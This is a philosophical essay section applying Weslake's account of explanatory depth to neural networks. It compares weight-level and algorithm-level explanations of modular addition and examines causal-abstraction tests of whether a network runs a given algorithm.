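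### Taste and smoking

Sober doubts that there is anything objective to disagree about. Ross reports in *Multiple Realizability, a Causal Perspective* that Sober thinks scientists choose a level of detail according to how much detail interests them, which Sober calls a matter of taste. On this view, the gas law explanation is more general, but preferring it for that reason is no more correct than preferring the molecular one. Weslake, by contrast, thinks abstraction is objectively valuable even when we are more interested in something else.

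Ross challenges Sober's view with his own example of smoking. With the same risks as before (20% from one carcinogen, 10% from the other, and half of all smokers inhaling each), 1,000 smokers will have about 100 cases of lung cancer from the first carcinogen and 50 from the second. For simplicity, suppose that none of these people would otherwise have had the disease:

| Change | Cases prevented | Cases remaining |
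|---|---|---|
| Remove only the first carcinogen | 100 | 50 |
| Remove only the second carcinogen | 50 | 100 |
| Stop everyone from smoking | 150 | 0 |

These numbers are objective, and they give us a good reason to cite smoking when we explain why lung cancer is so common among smokers.

But this question is about a whole group. If one patient inhaled the first carcinogen, the fact that a different carcinogen gives other people cancer does not help explain her illness. Even for the group, the example shows only that citing a single carcinogen is not enough. A complete account of what all 1,000 people inhaled and the effects of both carcinogens would cover all 150 cases. As with the steel ribbons, a wider question needs a wider explanation, but Weslake has to show that this explanation also answers the narrower question better.

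### The argument Weslake still needs

Weslake could avoid the problem by accepting that abstraction is an extrinsic virtue, so that an explanation has more explanatory value if we can use it to understand more things. Autonomy would then be true, but hardly anyone would disagree with it. Ross and Woodward could agree that the gas law explanation applies to more possible gases and still deny that it gives us a better understanding of this gas.

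If Weslake wants the more ambitious claim, he needs an argument that starts from the particular event and shows why it is valuable for the explanation to apply to other systems. Evidence from scientific practice cannot replace this argument, because the objection is about why scientists' preferences should count as preferences for better explanations.

We explain a gas one feature at a time, such as its pressure of 49,900 pascals, and countless other possible gases share that feature. The most natural argument for Weslake to make is that we have not fully explained why something has a feature until we know what it has in common with other things that have it. An explanation that applied only to one exact arrangement of molecules would then be incomplete, even as an explanation of the gas with that arrangement.

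This would connect the other systems to the one we are explaining, but it faces two problems. First, a fundamentalist could reply that we can work out what the gases have in common from the laws of mechanics, so the molecular explanation isn't missing anything. Second, what all the gases with this pressure most obviously have in common is the pressure itself, so we are back to the problem of using the pressure to explain itself. Weslake would have to say which shared features are explanatory, and the best answer so far is the interventionist one, that they are the features we could change to get a different pressure.

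## Explaining a neural network by its weights or by its algorithm

Nobody has produced the molecular explanation of a gas's pressure, which is one reason Woodward distrusts intuitions about whether the gas law would be a better explanation. In an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind modern chatbots, a researcher can read every number, change any of them and run the network again as often as she likes. For a few small networks, researchers also have a plausible higher-level explanation, so we can compare it with an explanation in terms of those numbers.

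This section applies Weslake's criterion to artificial neural networks, which he does not discuss. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) make the related argument that a complete mathematical description of a language model, written as one giant function, would be useless on its own for explaining what the model does in a particular context. They want researchers to look for causal mechanisms by intervening on the network's parts.

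This resembles Woodward's complaint about the molecular story, and Weslake's reply applies here too. Someone with the giant function and unlimited computing speed could calculate the output for any input, and after any change to the network.

### Two ways to explain an output

A neural network does arithmetic on its input in stages. Here is a tiny one with a single input, x:

A = max(0, 2x − 1)
B = max(0, 4x − 5)
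output = 3A + 2B

A and B are the network's hidden units, and the six numbers 2, −1, 4, −5, 3 and 2 are its weights. If x is 3, then A is 5, B is 7 and the output is 29. The architecture is which numbers to multiply and add, and in what order. Training a network means adjusting its weights little by little until the outputs are right.

A weight-level explanation derives the output from the weights, the architecture and the input. Its particular component is the input and the weights, and its general component is the architecture, a formula with variables for the weights. We could instead write the weights into the formula and count only the input as particular. This would not change which systems the explanation applies to, but it would hide that we can ask what would have happened with different weights.

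An algorithm-level explanation derives the output from the procedure the network carries out, regardless of which weights implement it. Its particular component is only the input, and its general component is the procedure.

The weight-level explanation is fairly abstract. The same weights give the same output on a laptop, on a graphics chip or with pencil and paper, apart from tiny rounding differences, so the explanation leaves out everything about transistors and electrons. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) puts the weights and the hardware together at the lowest of the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. The middle level is the algorithm, and the highest is the goal of the computation. To apply Weslake's criterion, we have to separate the weights from the hardware, because many kinds of hardware can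 run the same weights.

Explaining a network by its weights and explaining it by its algorithm are both nonfundamental explanations in Weslake's sense. Comparing them therefore does not test autonomy, which concerns fundamental physics, but we can still use his ordering to rank them by depth.

### Adding on a circle

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after eleven o'clock is two o'clock, because we start again after twelve. Modulo 113, we start again from 0 after 112, so 50 + 80 is 17 rather than 130.

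Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network used for language models, to do this. It had 512 hidden units and, going by its dimensions, about 227,000 weights. Given 50, 80 and an equals sign, the network scores each number from 0 to 112, and its answer is the number with the highest score. The training data covered 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got these pairs right and most of the others wrong, as if it had memorised a table. After about 10,000 rounds of training, it began to get nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this late jump "grokking".

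By examining the weights, Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network adds numbers by adding angles. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) calls the procedure the trigonometric algorithm. It uses five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and works as follows:

1. For each frequency, place the number a on a circle at an angle of 360° × ka/113, recorded as a cosine and a sine. Do the same for b.
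2. Find the cosine and sine of the two angles' sum, using the rules cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.
3. For every possible answer c, find the cosine of the gap between this sum and c's own angle. The cosine is 1 if there is no gap and −1 if the two are on opposite sides of the circle.
4. Add up the five cosines for each c, and choose the c with the highest total.

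At frequency 14, the number 50 is at 70.1° and 80 is at 328.1°. These angles add up to 398.2°, which is the same direction as 38.2°. The number 17 is also at 38.2°, so its cosine is 1. But 25 is at 35.0°, so close that its cosine is 0.998, and a little noise could lead to the wrong answer. The other frequencies prevent this, because they arrange the numbers in a different order round the circle:

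| Possible answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are 33 and 1, which tie, and the correct answer, 17, scores well above both. The table weights the five frequencies equally, whereas the network gives frequencies 42 and 52 about one and a half times as much weight as the others.

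Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. The network did much worse when they removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, and slightly better when they removed everything except those five.

### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

This was the first detailed account of how a network does modular addition, and later researchers have disputed parts of it. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They found that some networks seemed to add angles, as Nanda and colleagues had described, and called this the clock algorithm. Other networks used a different method, which the researchers called the pizza algorithm.

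The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 10 and 6 all add up to 4, and the halfway point of each pair lies on the line through 2 and 8. Each possible answer has its own line, so a network can find the answer by checking which line the halfway point is on. This doesn't work when the two numbers are opposite each other, because their halfway point is the centre of the face, where all the lines meet. For example, 11 and 5 add up to 4, and 12 and 6 add up to 6, but both pairs have the same halfway point, so the network can't use it to tell the answers apart.

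The two algorithms therefore lead to different scores for an answer c. With w = 360° × k/59, they are:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza score depends on how far apart the two inputs are. One of the pizza networks mainly used the frequencies 17, 3 and 44. If its two inputs are equal, the extra factor is 1 at every frequency, so the right answer gets a total of 3. If the inputs are 26 apart, the factors are about 0.03, 0.53 and 0.34, and the right answer gets 0.90. When Zhong and colleagues reduced this network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while a clock network with three circles got every answer right.

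The algorithm a network learned depended on its architecture. Attention, a component of transformers, controls how much each part of the input contributes to a calculation and makes it easy to multiply inputs together. Networks with full attention tended to learn the clock algorithm, and those with fixed, uniform attention tended to learn the pizza algorithm. Many networks learned neither algorithm. By a strict test, only about a third of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and some of the rest arranged them on lines or twisted curves.

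McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. They base this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. To add 8 and 11 modulo 15, for example, we can work out that the answer leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. The only number from 0 to 14 with both remainders is 4.

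This method needs a modulus with smaller factors, and 113 is prime. But each frequency still sorts the numbers into rough groups. At frequency 14, the numbers 1, 9, 17, 25 and 33 are next to each other on the circle, and at other frequencies 17 has different neighbours. On this account, each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of neighbours, and the right answer is the only number near the centre of every group. McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. They compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that run the same search but store their data differently.

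Their evidence covers transformers and simpler networks without attention, all with one to four layers. When they replaced the activity of the hidden units with simple waves, most networks stayed just as accurate. However, the later layers of transformers needed more complicated waves than the first layer did.

The same group has since questioned whether networks learn the clock algorithm at all. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the first layer of hidden units, both networks had the flat disc of averaged points that is supposed to distinguish pizzas from clocks. The group concludes that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

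Work from 2026 mostly keeps the circular arrangement but revises the rest of the account. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the arrangement as a robust finding across studies of modular addition, which fits poorly with the many exceptions that Zhong and colleagues reported. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes two-layer networks as taking a majority vote, in which each hidden unit favours certain answers according to its own frequency and starting angle, and these biases cancel out. But Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, proves that a single unit trained on the task need not settle on one frequency. Training a network to add therefore does not guarantee that it learns the tidy version of the algorithm.

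### Which explanation is more abstract

Suppose for now that the network that adds modulo 113 runs the trigonometric algorithm, and we want to explain why it answered 17. The weight-level explanation cites the inputs 50 and 80 and all 227,000 weights, and its general component is the transformer's architecture. The algorithm-level explanation cites only the inputs, and its general component is the four-step procedure with its five frequencies.

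Any system with those weights and that architecture also runs the algorithm, since the weights and architecture determine what it calculates. The algorithm-level explanation therefore applies wherever the weight-level explanation does. It is more abstract if it also applies to at least one other possible system.

Finding another system is easy. In the tiny network, we can swap the two hidden units, as long as each keeps its own weights:

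A = max(0, 4x − 5)
B = max(0, 2x − 1)
output = 2A + 3B

The list of weights is now different, but the output is the same for every x. Four different hidden units can be ordered in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, and 512 can be ordered in more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ ways. We can also double the weights going into a unit and halve the weight coming out. For example, max(0, 4x − 2) multiplied by 1.5 always equals max(0, 2x − 1) multiplied by 3. Any positive number works in place of two, so infinitely many weight settings carry out the same calculation.

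These are arguably the same network with its parts relabelled, and an explanation is not impressive just because it still holds after relabelling. But the algorithm also allows larger differences between networks. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) includes a proof about three idealised networks, two of which use square waves in place of some or all of the smooth cosine waves. All three almost surely add without error as the number of hidden units goes to infinity, even though their units start at random angles.

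Architectures can differ too. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) concerns a network that generates images and adds numbers shown as pictures. Its internal calculations also fit the trigonometric rules for adding angles, but an explanation that lists the weights of a transformer with 512 hidden units does not apply to it.

These other architectures help with the problem about disjunctions. A defender of the weights could list every setting of this transformer's weights that carries out the algorithm, joined by "or". Weslake answered the corresponding move about the gas by pointing to imaginary gases that obey a different mechanics. Here the list leaves out image generators and networks without attention, which people have actually built. Clarke's longer list would cover every architecture and be as abstract as the algorithm,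 but it would lose the invariance of the weights, as the longer list for the gas lost the invariance of the fundamental laws.

The algorithm-level explanation is not the most abstract one available, either:

| Why the network gave the answer 17 | Where the explanation applies |
|---|---|
| It has these weights and this architecture | Only networks with exactly these weights |
| It adds angles at these five frequencies | Any network that does so, whatever its weights |
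| It uses several frequencies to narrow down the answer | Clocks and pizzas, with any suitable frequencies |
| It adds modulo 113 | Anything that adds correctly, including a printed table of all 12,769 sums |

The explanation in the bottom row comes close to explaining the answer by the answer itself, as when we explained the gas's pressure by the single number nT/V. It is not empty, because we can use it to work out what the network would have answered for any other pair. But we cannot use it to work out what would happen if somebody interfered with the network's insides. For instance, removing frequency 52 would reduce the lead of 17 over 33 in the earlier table from 2.41 to 0.76. We can work this out from the five frequencies, but not from the fact that the network adds modulo 113.

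We lose some information at each step down the table. The pizza algorithm lets us predict that the network will have difficulty with inputs 26 apart at frequency 17. The more abstract algorithm of McCracken and colleagues covers both pizzas and clocks, so we cannot use it alone to predict which pairs of inputs will be difficult. There is therefore a trade-off between abstraction and invariance within the algorithm level, as well as between algorithms and weights.

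*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports a further case, found by Feucht and colleagues in Llama-3.1-8B, a large language model from Meta. To answer "What month is six months after August?", the model reuses its base-10 mechanism for ordinary addition instead of a separate one that counts in twelves. So a system can do modular addition correctly without an algorithm specific to that modulus, and the explanation "it adds modulo 12" covers systems that work in quite different ways.

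### What the weights explain better

The weight-level explanation is more invariant because we can use it to answer far more questions about what would have happened. Suppose we add 1 to the weight that multiplies A in the last line of the tiny network, with x still at 3. In the original version, the weight goes from 3 to 4 and the output rises from 29 to 34. In the version with the units swapped, the weight goes from 2 to 3 and the output rises from 29 to 36. The two versions always give the same output when unedited, but we can't use an explanation that covers both to predict the effect of this edit, because covering both means leaving out the features that determine it.

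The same applies to the exact scores. The five cosines leave 5% of the variation in the network's scores unexplained, and the weights account for all of it. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares networks that learned to add modulo 31 and differed only in their random starting weights. Although the networks rely on the same kind of computation, their scores had a correlation of only 0.446, where 1 would be perfect agreement. What remained of the scores after accounting for that computation had a correlation of 0.235. The algorithm may be enough to explain why a network gave the answer 17, but much of the explanation for the exact score it gave 17 is peculiar to that network.

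An algorithm explains a network's mistakes only in part. If a network answered 33 for 50 + 80, the trigonometric algorithm could not be the whole explanation, since it leads to 17. We could say that 33 is the most likely mistake because it has the highest score of any wrong answer, and the pizza algorithm lets us predict which pairs of inputs the network is most likely to get wrong. But to explain why it got one of those pairs wrong and another right, we would need the weights.

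A network may also have only partly learned the algorithm. Nanda and colleagues found that the trigonometric algorithm formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 rounds of training, while the network still relied on what it had memorised. The network then lost the memorised answers over the next few thousand rounds. An answer from the middle of this period may depend on both the algorithm and memorisation, and the weight-level explanation covers the mixture without having to separate them.

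The weights also determine what happens with inputs the algorithm does not cover. For example, someone could enter 50 followed by two equals signs. An equals sign has no place on the circles, so we can't use the algorithm to predict the result. The network will still give a score to every number from 0 to 112, and we can calculate those scores from the weights.

| What if… | From the algorithm | From the weights |
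|---|---|---|
| the inputs had been 50 and 81? | The answer would be 18 | The answer would be 18, with exact scores |
| someone had removed frequency 52? | The lead of 17 over 33 would shrink | The exact new scores |
| someone had doubled one particular weight? | No answer | The exact new scores |
| someone had entered an equals sign instead of 80? | No answer | The exact scores |

These unusual inputs are different from the about 8,900 pairs that were merely absent from the training data. The algorithm explains why the network gets those pairs right. The angles add up in the same way whether or not a pair appeared in training. With the weights alone, we can check the pairs one by one and find that each answer is correct, much like checking all 5,040 orders of the bridges of Königsberg. Most people would feel that they still did not know why the network succeeds.

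As with the bridges, a fundamentalist can attribute this feeling to our own limits. This case still supports Weslake better than the gas did, since researchers have both explanations and keep looking for the algorithm after they have the weights. But they have practical reasons to look. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers already know essentially everything about a network at the level of its weights and yet don't understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations that help people predict and control networks. A calculator of unlimited speed could predict every output without understanding anything in this sense.

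Weslake's criterion supports the claim that if the network runs the trigonometric algorithm, the algorithm-level explanation of its answer is more abstract and the weight-level explanation is more invariant. Each would then be deeper in one respect. Invariance will matter more to someone who plans to edit the weights or give the network strange inputs, while abstraction will matter more to someone who wants to know whether other networks will add correctly for the same reason.

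If the network does not run the algorithm, even the ranking by abstraction fails, because only the weight-level explanation would apply to this network, however many other networks the algorithm-level explanation fitted. A fit of 95% leaves some doubt about whether the network runs the algorithm, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues would deny that it adds angles in the way Nanda and colleagues described.

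## Whether a network can be said to run one algorithm

An algorithm can explain a network's answer only if the network runs it. Correct answers do not prove that it does, since a printed table of all 12,769 sums would give the same answers. Researchers therefore compare what happens inside the network with the algorithm's intermediate steps. Their main formal test is causal abstraction, but some versions are so easy to pass that they would make Weslake's ordering useless for comparing algorithms.

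### Swapping values between inputs

An interchange intervention replaces a value in a computation with the one it would have had for another input. Suppose an algorithm adds three numbers by first calculating S = a + b, and then S + c. Given 4, 3 and 2, S is 7 and the answer is 9. Given 5, 6 and 1, S is 11. If we run the algorithm on 4, 3 and 2 but replace S with 11, the answer should be 11 + 2 = 13.

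Now take two tiny networks, each with two hidden units whose values it adds to get the output. The left-first network has the units a + b and c, and the right-first network has a and b + c. Both answer correctly for every input, but they respond differently when we run them on 4, 3 and 2 and swap in values from the run on 5, 6 and 1:

| What we swap in | Left-first network | Right-first network |
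|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 + 2 = 9 | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| The first unit | 11 + 2 = 13 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| The second unit | 7 + 1 = 8 | 4 + 7 = 11 |
| Both units | 11 + 1 = 12 | 5 + 7 = 12 |

The left-first network passes the test if we match S with its first unit, because the output is then 13, as the algorithm predicts. The right-first network has nothing to match with S. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of outputs that agree with the algorithm when researchers repeat such swaps for many pairs of inputs.

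Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the general condition as an equation:

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is a change to the network. The function τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. The equation requires that we get the same result whether we change the network, run it and translate the outcome, or translate the change first and run the algorithm with it. Geiger and colleagues adopt the interventionist account of explanation, so for them an algorithm that meets this condition helps answer w-questions about the network.

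Trained networks seldom keep each variable in its own units. Psychologists study abstract thought with a task that shows two pairs of objects and asks whether both pairs match or both differ. An obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. According to Geiger and colleagues, researchers who trained a network on this task could not match those intermediate results with any sets of units until they rotated the space of the units' values, so that each new variable was a weighted mixture of many units. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama adds, describes the usual way to find such mixtures, which is to train them until swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm would give.

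### One small network, thousands of explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether such tests single out one explanation. They used networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units that calculates XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to calculate XOR. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether either input is true without the other.

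They tested every part of the network as a separate network and found 85 parts, or circuits, that calculated XOR perfectly on their own. They then listed the logic gates, such as AND and OR, that each unit in a circuit could be calculating, and found about 536 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They also searched in the other direction, starting with just two algorithms for XOR and looking for ways to map them onto groups of units that passed the interchange test without error. They found 159 such mappings, including some for each algorithm.

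As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from the network, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from the algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

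If one algorithm fits a network in two places, Weslake's account is unharmed, because the algorithm-level explanation does not specify a place and so still applies. A more troubling case is when two different algorithms fit the same network. Each also fits some possible networks that the other doesn't, so neither is more abstract than the other, although both may be more abstract than the weights. Weslake's ordering would then leave us with two deep explanations that give different intermediate steps.

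Some of these explanations may conflict less than they seem to. A unit that holds the number of true inputs (0, 1 or 2) calculates OR if we count any value above 0 as "true", and AND if we count only 2. Both readings are correct, and the unit holds more information than either one uses. Méloux and colleagues also point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which give the same predictions. But if this view is right, we should not speak of *the* algorithm that a network runs.

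### Matching any algorithm to any network

Let us add a spare unit, b − c, to the right-first network, with no connection to the output. The weights still show that the network adds b and c first, and the spare unit does nothing. But if the three units hold h₁, h₂ and h₃, we can now describe them with three new variables:

u = h₁ + (h₂ + h₃)/2
v = (h₂ − h₃)/2
w = h₁

The variables u, v and w equal a + b, c and a. When a, b and c are 4, 3 and 2, the units hold 4, 5 and 1, so u is 7, v is 2 and w is 4. If we replace u with 11 and translate back to the units, they hold 4, 9 and 5, and the output is 4 + 9 = 13. The same calculation works for every pair of inputs, so the right-first network now passes the test for an algorithm that adds a and b first.

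We managed this by moving the network into a state that gives the answer we wanted. It was enough that the hidden units preserved all three inputs and that, for each possible answer, some state of those units led to it. Without the spare unit, no mapping would work, because the inputs 4, 3, 2 and 4, 1, 4 would both leave the units at 4 and 5, but after the swap the algorithm predicts 13 for the first and 15 for the second.

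Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general result of this kind. If we allow any reversible mapping, however complicated, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable.
- Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
- In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
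- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

They argue that these conditions are reasonable for real networks, and prove that transformers with random starting weights almost surely meet the condition about preserving information, if we ignore rounding.

Their experiments go further than the theorem, because some of their networks cannot do the task. On the task with two pairs of objects, the non-linear mappings they trained reached near-perfect accuracy in every layer of a trained network, and over 80% in a network with random weights. They also tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Ann and Ben went out, and Ben gave a mango to", which should end with "Ann". Only the two larger models learned to do this, but the mappings matched an algorithm for it almost perfectly to models of every size with random weights. A network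 with random weights has not learned any procedure for finding the right name, so the match must come from the mapping.

Weslake's criterion needs a stricter standard for when a network runs an algorithm. On his account, an explanation applies to a system only if its generalization holds there. If any reversible mapping counts, the clock algorithm "holds" in every network that adds correctly and meets the other conditions, and so do the pizza algorithm and every other way of adding that fits. All of them would be equally abstract, and nearly as abstract as the bare statement that the network adds modulo 113. We could claim this abstraction without finding out anything about how the network works. Disjunctions also let us gain abstraction too easily, but there we added alternatives to the explanans, whereas here we keep the explanans the same and lower the standard for applying it.

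If the explanation must include the mapping, it could be as concrete as the list of weights, because a mapping complicated enough to match any algorithm to a particular network probably fits few other networks. Saying only that some mapping exists gives almost no information.

### Which mappings to allow

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear mappings, in which each new variable is a weighted sum of the units' values. Many researchers think networks store information this way, and later layers can easily read it. In the experiments with Pythia, linear mappings improved roughly as the model got better at the task, while the most complicated mappings did well even before training. But Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, so a linear test might miss an algorithm that a network runs.

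It can also find algorithms that the network does not run. The mapping for the right-first network was linear, and *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in language models. The paper first tests an absurd rule of grammar, on which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. No competent model follows this rule, but a model does store the subject's gender, and another direction among its units affects whether the next verb is singular or plural. A nearly ordinary linear mapping joined the two and made the model look as if it followed the rule.

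Their other case is one that researchers had taken seriously. Adding 27 and 64 involves carrying a one, because 7 and 4 make 11. If Llama-3.1-8B has a variable for this carried one, then replacing its value with the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers found a linear mapping that did this. But when they erased the two directions it used, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with about 99.1% after erasing two random directions. The model therefore hardly seems to need the supposed variable. They add that language models sometimes compensate for missing parts, so the result is strong evidence but not proof.

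The same check works for the right-first network. If we delete the spare unit, the network adds as well as before, but we can no longer find a + b in it. So a better standard would require the network to use the variable in normal operation, as well as respond correctly when we change it. This would help Weslake, since it would stop an algorithm from applying to every network that gives the right answers. But the researchers admit that it is hard to define when two directions in a network operate independently.

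Geiger and colleagues are instead inclined to accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some mapping meets their condition, but to deny that every true claim of this kind is deeply explanatory. One of their examples is a circuit for the task with two pairs that calculates the final answer in one step, without comparing the second pair separately. With a suitable mapping, it still counts as implementing the algorithm that compares both pairs. They suggest that we are reluctant to accept this because of our ideas about good explanation, and that good explanations also help us predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training. For example, if a child who can do the task with shapes and faces has learned a general way of comparing pairs, she should also manage it with arrows that point up or down.

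The experiments with Pythia give some support to the idea that prediction can rule out odd mappings. When Sutter and colleagues tested a mapping on names that had not appeared in its training, it failed. But their mappings did work for new inputs of a familiar kind, so prediction rules out odd mappings less cleanly than one would like. Geiger and colleagues also say that the mappings were strikingly hard to find. That was true of only one algorithm, which merely copies the first object before working out the answer and stayed near 50%.

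For Weslake, the problem with this reply is that it gives abstraction little role. Whether the algorithm still describes this network on new inputs is a question about invariance. Geiger and colleagues also think good explanations suit the goals and limits of the people who use them, and a fundamentalist would readily agree.

### How much error an algorithm can have

Real networks can match an algorithm approximately, though the discussion so far has assumed either an exact match or none. The five cosines left 5% of the variation in the modular addition network's scores unexplained. If a generalization has to hold exactly, the trigonometric algorithm does not apply to that network, and only the weight-level explanation does. Weslake has to allow some error, as he does when he applies the ideal gas law to real gases.

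Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call an algorithm η-faithful if its output differs from the network's by at most η on every input in the task. A larger η lets the algorithm apply to more networks, so raising η is another way to make an explanation more abstract without otherwise improving it. We therefore have to fix how much error to allow before we compare two explanations.

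What we want to explain can sometimes settle how much error an algorithm-level explanation can tolerate. When we added up the five cosines for 50 + 80, the total was 5.00 for the right answer, 17, and 2.59 for the highest-scoring wrong answers. If no score is off by more than 1.2, 17 still has the highest total. So an algorithm-level explanation whose scores are off by 1 can explain why the network answered 17, but not why 17 got the exact score it did.

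Average accuracy is less useful because it does not show where the errors are. Suppose someone proposes that a network adds two-digit numbers column by column and never carries. This gives the right answer for 27 + 61 but not for 27 + 64. It works whenever the final digits sum to less than ten, which is true of 55 of the 100 possible pairs, and fails otherwise. Its average accuracy is therefore only 55%, even though it predicts every answer within that range. Even there it may be the wrong explanation, because the network might check for a carried one each time and find none.

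We can also remove an error by changing the algorithm. If a network wrongly answers 33 for 50 + 80 and gets everything else right, the rule "add modulo 113, except that 50 + 80 is 33" fits it exactly. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm may explain more even though it fits less well. It may predict better, and it lets us say that the network made a mistake. Abstraction doesn't favor the simpler algorithm. If we allow no errors, only the rule with the exception applies to this network. If we allow one error, each rule applies to some networks that the other doesn't, so neither is more abstract.

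### Finding the same algorithm in many networks

Researchers often look for the same algorithm in many trained networks. Sun and Toneva can check whether two networks share an algorithm without knowing what it is. They change parts of each network that do not matter to the task to make several versions of it. If one network's internal values resemble the other network's as closely as they resemble those of its own versions, the two networks probably work in the same way.

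To test the method, they wrote six procedures for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for repeats. For each procedure, they coded one network by hand and generated 100 variants that had to follow the same procedure. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between procedures that sort and procedures that look for repeats. They also compared language models on sentences like the one about Ann and Ben. Similarity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two families.

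These results about GPT-2 and Pythia concern actual reach, which is how many existing networks use a procedure. Weslake measures depth by possible reach, so being common does not make a procedure deeper, as with the snails' neural circuits. The 600 variants are better evidence of possible reach. The researchers made each variant follow a chosen procedure, so the variants show what can carry out that procedure, but not which procedure a network tends to learn without being made to follow one.

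Researchers still care how many actual systems an explanation applies to. If a model with 160 million weights works the same way as one with 2.8 billion, they can study the small one to understand the large one. They may also want to know why training keeps leading to the same procedure, but that is a different question from why one network gave one answer.

Sun and Toneva also come close to the numerical measure that Weslake doubted anyone could justify. They define an algorithm's interpretive compression as the distance between the two most different ways of setting up a given architecture to carry it out. It is greatest when the algorithm specifies no intermediate steps and any mapping is allowed, which fits the theorem about arbitrary mappings. But it depends on how we measure distance between networks, just as counting the arrangements of the four particles depended on whether we counted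 their colours. It also measures only how spread out the networks are, so adding more between the two extremes would not change it.

### Whether abstraction is on the list of virtues

With so many explanations passing the same tests, researchers need other reasons to choose between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, begin with a real case in which two research groups gave inconsistent explanations of what appeared to be the same model. They then draw up a list of explanatory virtues from the philosophy of science, which they define as properties that reliably indicate truth. Abstraction, in Weslake's sense, is not on the list, though several of the virtues are close to it:

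| Virtue | An explanation has it if | How it compares with abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | it makes definite predictions, so that few outcomes are likely if it is true | Often pulls the other way |
| Unification | it connects several observations | Concerns observations, not possible systems |
| Fruitfulness | it predicts data that nobody had when they proposed it | Concerns data that actually turn up |
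| Simplicity | it posits few things, or is short to state | Abstract explanations are often simple but need not be |
| Hard to vary | small changes to it would make it fit worse or make it more complicated | Discourages unnecessary parts, like Weslake's rule against redundancy |
| Lawfulness | it appeals to general laws about networks | Concerns the general component alone |

Unification sounds the most like abstraction, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi equate it with scope. But their definition compares the joint probability of several observations with the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose we think a network is equally likely to have learned to add or to get every sum wrong. The chance that it gets two particular sums right is then 1/2. If the two results were independent, with the same odds for each, it would be 1/4. The hypothesis connects the two observations by making them twice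 as likely to occur together, and it would do so even if no other possible network could add.

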